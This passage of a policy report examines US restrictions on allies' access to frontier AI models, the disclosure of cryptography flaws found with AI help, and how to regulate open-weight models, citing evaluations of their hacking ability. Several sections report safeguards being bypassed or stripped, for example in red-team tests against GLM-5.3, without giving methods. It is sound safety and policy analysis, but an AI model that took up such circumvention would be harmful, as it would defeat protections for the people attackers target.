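Unless an operator obtained special approval, Poland could have imported at most enough H100s in three years for half a gigafactory. Newer chips would have used up the allowance sooner because they are faster.

The US rule left ten EU members unrestricted and capped the other 17, which made little sense in a single market where a company can serve Polish customers from a German data centre. Two members of the European Commission objected on the day Washington announced the rule, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

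Under the rule, a capped country could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington and aligning its export controls and technology security with American policy. This was the clearest attempt so far to use access as a reward for coordination, but nobody found out whether it would work. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, saying it "stifled American innovation" and treated dozens of countries as second-tier. Mayer Brown describes what followed as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

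Older rules stayed in force. They require licences for advanced chips sent to China and several dozen other countries, but generally not for buyers from European allies. In place of a global system, the administration made deals:

- In August 2025 the EU said in a joint statement with the United States that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, and promised to align its security requirements with American ones.
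- In November 2025 Commerce allowed state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each.
- In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, with partners including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom.
- The same month, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, in return for 25% of the revenue.

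Six months after that last decision, the administration barred Britons and Canadians from Fable. The two decisions are not equivalent, because Fable was Anthropic's best public model and the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip. Still, an ally could reasonably question how much it gained from its alliance with the United States.

The diffusion rule would have offended Poland, but it made every country's status clear and gave companies 120 days to prepare. It also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, though not the use of a model over the internet. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the rule would have created the control category for such weights, and its withdrawal left Commerce without one. The administration dropped the published rule as too restrictive, then used a private letter to restrict its closest allies more severely than the rule would have.

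### Who heard first about the cryptography flaws

Governments also have to decide who hears about what a model discovers. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, with help from unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. Organisations have to move to the "post-quantum" standards, which don't share the weaknesses.

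The companies had found the flaws "in recent months", promptly told the US government, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The NSA issued its public warning on 2 December. Britain's cyber agency, briefed by the United States, then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

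It is not publicly known when other allies learned of it. They knew by 2 December, because the NSA's warning was public, though a warning without the technical details is much less useful than a briefing. Canada or Australia may have heard earlier through their intelligence alliance with Britain and the United States, but the alliance rarely announces such things. No published source shows whether France, Germany, Japan or the EU had earlier notice.

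There are good reasons to tell few people about a flaw like this, since anyone who learns the method could use it, and the more governments know, the more likely it is to leak. But Washington could have told its allies to speed up their move to post-quantum standards without revealing the method, as it eventually did with the public.

Extra notice is valuable because the move is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish theirs several years from now, but now aim for the first half of 2027. A finance ministry has much older systems and fewer engineers. If it had heard in October, it could have begun two months sooner. Public confusion also did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

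The discovery also exposes a possible gap in the Paris Call, in which both companies promised rapid alerts about incidents. The promise may not apply when a model helps its own developer break a code, because the model has not malfunctioned and nobody has misused it. Yet few events would interest the other signatories more. To hear about the next discovery of this kind, they will have to negotiate a separate arrangement and persuade Washington to allow it.

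### Whether access gives allies a reason to align

Access can encourage allies to cooperate. After the June order, their first reaction at Evian was to ask for a way to regain access. ENISA accepted limits on its use of Mythos. Carney was willing to let the United States lead a coalition on AI, even after the cut-off. A formal scheme could offer allied governments early access if they guarded their accounts well, shared incident reports and kept the technology from hostile states, which most of them want to do anyway.

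An ally will change its policy in return for access only if it expects the access to last. The June order set no conditions that allies could meet. It barred British citizens regardless of what their government did about China, security or AI regulation, and it ended through a deal between Anthropic and the Commerce Department in which no ally took part. In September the White House briefly tried to keep new models from Britain's testing institute until American officials had seen them. Britain got little protection from aligning itself with Washington on AI more closely than most of Europe has.

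The administration's use of access controls so far has probably harmed coordination. The damage is limited, because Fable was available again within three weeks and the allies have few alternative suppliers. But it could grow without Washington noticing, because an ally that decided in June 2026 to rely less on the United States will keep buying American technology while it builds its own data centres and models, which takes years.

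The administration could reduce the harm by publishing which countries qualify for early access, what they must do to keep it, and how much notice they will get before it ends. This would take away some of its freedom to act suddenly, but an exception for emergencies would preserve most of that freedom, provided it applied to dangerous uses of a model and not to all foreign nationals.

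## Whether to restrict models whose weights are published

The US government could make Fable 5 unavailable with one letter because Anthropic and its hosts controlled every copy. It could not do the same to Kimi K2, because Moonshot published the model's weights in 2025 and everyone who downloaded them can keep using them. Western governments disagree about whether the fact that published weights cannot be recalled is mainly a benefit or mainly a danger. The EU puts duties on developers who publish the most capable models, the United States encourages American developers to publish, and Britain, Canada and Japan have no rules specifically about publishing weights.

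### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Independence from American companies became a much stronger argument for open models after June 2026. A company that ran a downloaded model could have kept working through the Fable cut-off without interruption. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, lists this independence among the benefits of open models, since a provider can't change or retire a model that users have downloaded.

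Open models, even Chinese ones, also protect privacy, because a hospital can run one on its own machines and keep its patient records there. They can also be cheaper, because any company with enough chips can offer a published model as a service and compete on price. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, about 45 times less.

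Researchers need a model's weights to study how it arrives at an answer, because a chat window shows them only what it writes. The weights also let them repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Some of AISI's own safety research depends on having access to weights.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the tools it would use to correct a mistake. When Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter and applied it to everyone. The Chinese developer Z.ai can release a safer version of its GLM model, but it can't make a criminal delete the old one. Nor can it watch for misuse or close an account. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards, often with little effort. Thousands of versions without safeguards already circulate, according to CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*.

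Supporters of restriction emphasise that publishing a dangerous model's weights cannot be undone, whereas a government that holds back a harmless model for six months can still allow it later. This argument is strong for a model far ahead of anything people can already download. It is weaker for other models, because delay also does harm and an old model becomes less dangerous over time. Hardly anyone would use an open model from 2023 to attack a bank, for example, when much better ones are free.

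### Marginal risk

How far ahead a model is matters so much because most of the dispute is about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

Suppose criminal groups attack 1,000 clinics a year and succeed 50 times with the tools they have. If a new open model raised that to 70, it would add 20 break-ins. If the clinics used the same model to repair their software and prevented 12 of those, the net increase would be eight. Some of the criminals might also have got the same help from a closed model through a stolen account, which would reduce the figure further.

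OpenAI reasoned this way before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. That version was still weaker than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and added only a little to what other open models could do.

It is hard to choose a baseline for measuring how much danger a new model adds. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing attack code, while GLM-5.2, a month older, scored 24%. If a regulator compares each model only with the previous one, every increase looks small, and it could approve ten of them without considering the total. If it compares every model with what people could download in, say, January 2026, it blames the newest developer for danger that competitors created. A regulator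 would need both comparisons, the first to judge the developer and the second to decide how urgently the country's hospitals and banks need better defences.

### The EU's exemption and when it ends

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models only from the documentation duties. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model.

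The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret these conditions strictly. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires very large companies to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama licence does. A developer that charges for the model also loses the exemption. Many models that people call "open source" therefore don't qualify for the Act's exemption.

Under the EU's AI Act, an open licence doesn't exempt developers from the duties that apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds a threshold. The developer of such a model has the same duties as OpenAI or Google, including testing, risk reduction and incident reports. It can't monitor downloaded copies, so it has to do most of this work before publication, and it should assume that some users will remove the safeguards.

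The EU's Code of Practice already contains a kind of marginal-risk test. Signatories normally have to protect their models' weights against theft, but not if anyone can download a more capable model. As open models improve, this exception covers a growing number of closed models.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible as a provider too. The Commission's guidelines set the line at a third of the computation that went into the original, and the company's duties then cover only its modification. For Kimi K2, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the line is 10²⁴. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second, that is

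10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 700,000 chip-hours

or about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. This is generous to a small firm that adapts a model to Danish tax law. But stripping out safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that computation, so a person who does it and uploads the result doesn't become a provider either. The rule measures the size of a change, and the most dangerous changes can be very small.

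### The American line since 2024

In a 2023 executive order, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, whether the government should restrict open weights. The agency reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence on marginal risk, agree on warning signs and be ready to act if they appeared.

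Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models more strongly. It treated them as a source of American influence, because businesses and universities around the world might build on them. It left the decision to publish to the developer, and it also called for better access to computing power for start-ups and academics.

The administration has not restricted American open models since. According to people briefed on the August 2026 testing framework, it doesn't cover them. Officials may examine a closed model that is very capable at hacking for up to 30 days, but the framework would therefore not apply if the company published the model's weights, which is riskier. This gap has mattered little so far because the leading American developers keep their best models closed, but it would matter a great deal if one of them decided to publish the weights of its best model.

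The administration became more hostile to Chinese open models in 2026. Its policy now depends more on who publishes a model than on its capabilities.

### France, Britain, Canada and Japan

France applies the AI Act but has an unusually strong interest in open models. The French company Mistral AI made its name in 2023 by releasing its first model for anyone to download. Open models give users more control, which can help a European company with less money than OpenAI attract them. Mistral published Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 but has kept some other models closed. Large 3 uses about 41 billion parameters for each token, so Mistral would have had to train it on roughly 41 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold for the most capable models. A French government can therefore support the Act's duties on those models and still expect that they won't apply to most of Mistral's.

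Britain tests open models and publishes results, but has no power to stop a release. AISI also studies how developers could make published models safer. Developers of generative AI who sign Canada's voluntary code of 2023 agree to assess and reduce risks, but the code does not restrict publication. The Canadian developer Cohere released its Command A model in 2025 under a licence that bars commercial use, so it would not count as open source in the EU. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and carries no penalties. The Japanese government also helps pay for computing power for the country's developers, several of which publish weights.

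*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares rules in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to publish an advanced model. The Paris Call, which the Dutch government published on Government.nl as the "Paris Declaration on AI safety and security", did not set one. In that version, developers acknowledge "the risk posed by the removal or circumvention of safeguards" and the importance of dealing with it while "preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety purposes".

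Signatories with opposite business models could all accept that sentence. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to closed models, while Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs publish the weights of many of theirs. The sentence is one of the developers' clauses, so the governments promised nothing, and it sets no test or limit. Its list of benefits also omits independence from foreign suppliers, which is probably the benefit that matters most to France.

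Among the signatories, Mistral could still test a model with its safeguards removed before publishing it, since a criminal would use it that way. Hugging Face could refuse to host versions whose safeguards someone has removed for misuse. But Amazon, Meta and the Chinese developers, which publish some of the strongest open models, did not sign.

### What testers found

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is the best public evidence on hacking, because two governments ran it and described their method. UK AISI and CAISI gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. K3 never took full control of a target, while the most capable closed models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole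 attack once in ten attempts.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these figures compare the models' abilities rather than what customers can get from them. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, is stronger. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights while it completed safety work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) still got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this conclusion, but the result matches what the two governments found with Kimi K3.

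The evidence on biology is much thinner. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI (2026) compared it with. The non-profit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But refusal rates don't measure whether a model's answers would help a novice make a pathogen more than a textbook would. To estimate the marginal risk, researchers would have to compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet.

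Developers may also be able to make published models safer in biology. In 2025, researchers from AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI removed dangerous biological information from the data they used to train small models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them that information. They could still use it if someone supplied it in the question, and nobody has shown that the method works for a frontier model. The method is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, which relies on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

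### The gap behind closed models

The gap between open and closed models gives defenders time to prepare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at about three months overall on 3 December 2026. Raschka takes an open model's score on a general index on the day its weights come out, then finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown by 29 days, to 93.

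Open-weight models seem to trail closed ones by more in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average gap of four months on the research group's general index between January and May 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and put the hacking gap at six to seven months. AISI, which gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks from beginner to expert level and also ran simulated attacks on networks, had found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

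These results are compatible because they measure different abilities on different dates. The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on those with private questions. Developers of some open models may have trained them on the public questions or tuned them for those tests. All these gaps are measured from a model's release, so they exclude the stronger models that companies have internally, which nobody outside can measure.

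### A dated example: Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to members of its Glasswing programme on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed comparably on three new simulated networks with stronger security than earlier ones. Neither completed the institute's hardest network. The first defenders therefore had access to this level of hacking ability 148 days before a comparable model was available for anyone to download.

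Most defenders had much less time than that:

| Defender | Access to Mythos 5 | Days before 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Approved US organisations | 26 June, after the cut-off | 131 |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | By 10 September | At least 55 |
| A hospital outside the programme | None | 0 |

If ENISA had found a flaw in hospital software on 10 September and the manufacturer had taken 30 days to write and test a patch, hospitals would have had 25 days to install it before attackers could use a similar model to search for the same flaw. Many hospitals would have needed longer, because they can't switch off equipment that patients depend on.

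Publishing a security fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page. Software makers therefore need to deliver fixes almost as soon as they publish them, and better access to closed models won't do that for them.

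Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had made it pointless to restrict closed ones. This seems too pessimistic. Fasano and colleagues reported that Glasswing's members used an earlier Mythos model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before open models caught up. A few months' delay is valuable if defenders use it, but it isn't enough on its own.

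### Western rules and Chinese models

The best open models come from China, whose developers Western governments don't regulate. *Red Lines* (2026), an American study of the security risks, counted at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable systems with published weights. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026. When Raschka compared models, Ergo was at a level that a closed model had reached 177 days earlier.

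This makes a general Western ban on publication hard to defend. If Washington had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, attackers would still have had Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher, and honest businesses would have lost an American alternative. Judged by overall scores, publishing Ergo added little risk, though a model with a lower overall score could still be stronger in biology or hacking. Claude Fable 5.2 is different because it is well ahead of both. If Anthropic published its weights, everyone would immediately get abilities that Chinese developers might otherwise take months to match. A limit on Western publication makes sense for that kind of model even if China never adopts one.

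The AI Act applies to Chinese models offered in the EU, but enforcing it would be difficult. An open-source developer whose model is below the systemic-risk threshold doesn't need a representative in the EU. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence and a Dutch company still builds the model into a product, the Commission's guidelines treat the Dutch company as the provider. The Commission could then fine that company, but a firm that only downloaded a model such as Moonshot's Kimi would struggle to explain how it was trained. An order to withdraw the model also wouldn't remove copies that had already been downloaded.

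China might impose limits itself. In July 2026 its commerce ministry was discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restrictions on foreign access to top models, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Xi Jinping encouraged openness in a speech that month but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. Moonshot was still able to publish K3.1 Pro's weights three months later.

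### The distillation dispute

US officials blame American technology for part of the problem. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

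In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the text on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. Distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training, but it could help a lot in post-training, when a small number of good examples can teach a model to reason through a problem or use tools.

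People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, pointed to the new designs behind Kimi K3 and to K3.1 Pro's improvement after Anthropic had strengthened its defences.

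That timing is some evidence against the American view, and so is the shrinking gap. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, while K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. But Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved, or obtained them from another company's model. If the next two or three Chinese models fall further behind while American defences hold, the official's explanation will be much more plausible.

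The companies can make distillation harder without waiting for a law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has restricted users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. If such defences widen the gap, they will protect Anthropic's business and give hospitals and banks more time.

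### Bans, hosting, procurement and talks

In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Zhou found that it had not done so by mid-October 2026. A ban on using Chinese models would stop an American hospital from running Kimi, but it would not stop a ransomware gang. Such a ban might be justified to keep a hidden weakness out of a power station, but it would be a poor way to reduce misuse because it would mostly take the models away from people who obey the law.

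Governments could stop some attackers from using published models by regulating the cloud companies that rent out computing power. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so running it takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few criminals own such machines, but they can rent them, and a government could require cloud companies to check who their customers are and look for signs of an attack. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that controls work after publication only at the right chokepoints. Attackers could avoid the checks by using a cloud company in another country. The checks would also become less effective as smaller models improve. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up with the frontier within a year.

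Procurement is the easiest place to start, since a government can choose what it buys without regulating anyone else. A proposal published by Just Security would set standards for any model, Chinese or American, open or closed. Tests would check for backdoors and measure how easily outsiders can hijack the model. NIST can write such standards but can't make them binding, so a purchasing rule would give them force. This seems fairer than a rule based on nationality, and it would still work if a safe Chinese model or an unsafe American one appeared. But it would protect only the buyer and wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading and using the same model.

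Only an agreement with China, or a decision by China alone, could affect what Chinese developers publish. China has its own reasons to want limits, because anyone can use a Chinese model such as Kimi to attack Chinese hospitals too. An agreement on publishing models would also be easier to verify than most AI agreements. Inspectors may never detect a secret training run, but each side would know within hours if a company published a model it had promised to hold back, and could test the model itself.

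Governments could more realistically negotiate a delay than a ban. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a service on 24 October and published the weights 11 days later, and it had planned the same interval for K3. The British and American institutes published their assessment of K3 within that interval. If developers in China and the United States waited 60 days before publishing weights and gave testers access in the meantime, defenders could start repairs before the weights came out. Moonshot would lose some of its advantage over closed competitors, so Beijing would probably want concessions in return, perhaps on chips. Washington would have to accept the same delay for Amazon.

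### What should change each side's mind

In October 2026 a wave of critical software flaws became public that people began to call "Black October". The American researcher Nathan Lambert, a longtime supporter of open models, responded with *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert took the strain on emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. So many disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws before criminals do, or that attackers have already used them.

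Supporters of openness should change their minds if investigators trace serious attacks to open models and show that the attackers lacked the skill to carry them out otherwise. They should also change their minds if a trial finds that an open model with its safeguards removed helps novices with dangerous laboratory work well beyond what they can manage with the internet. A lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because Moonshot has no logs of how people use a model they have downloaded, whereas OpenAI can search its own logs for misuse.

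Supporters of restriction should reconsider if criminals turn out to rely mainly on stolen accounts for closed models, since limiting publication would then remove little of the danger. They should also reconsider if a method like the one AISI and EleutherAI tested keeps dangerous biological knowledge out of a frontier-sized model even after determined tampering.

Kimi K3.1 Pro offers an early test of both sides' arguments. Insurers and cyber agencies could compare successful attacks before and after 4 November 2026, for organisations with and without early access to a strong closed model. The case for delaying publication will be much stronger if losses rise mainly among small hospitals and town councils without that access. If losses stay flat through 2027 while stronger open models continue to be released, governments will have little reason to restrict models of this kind.
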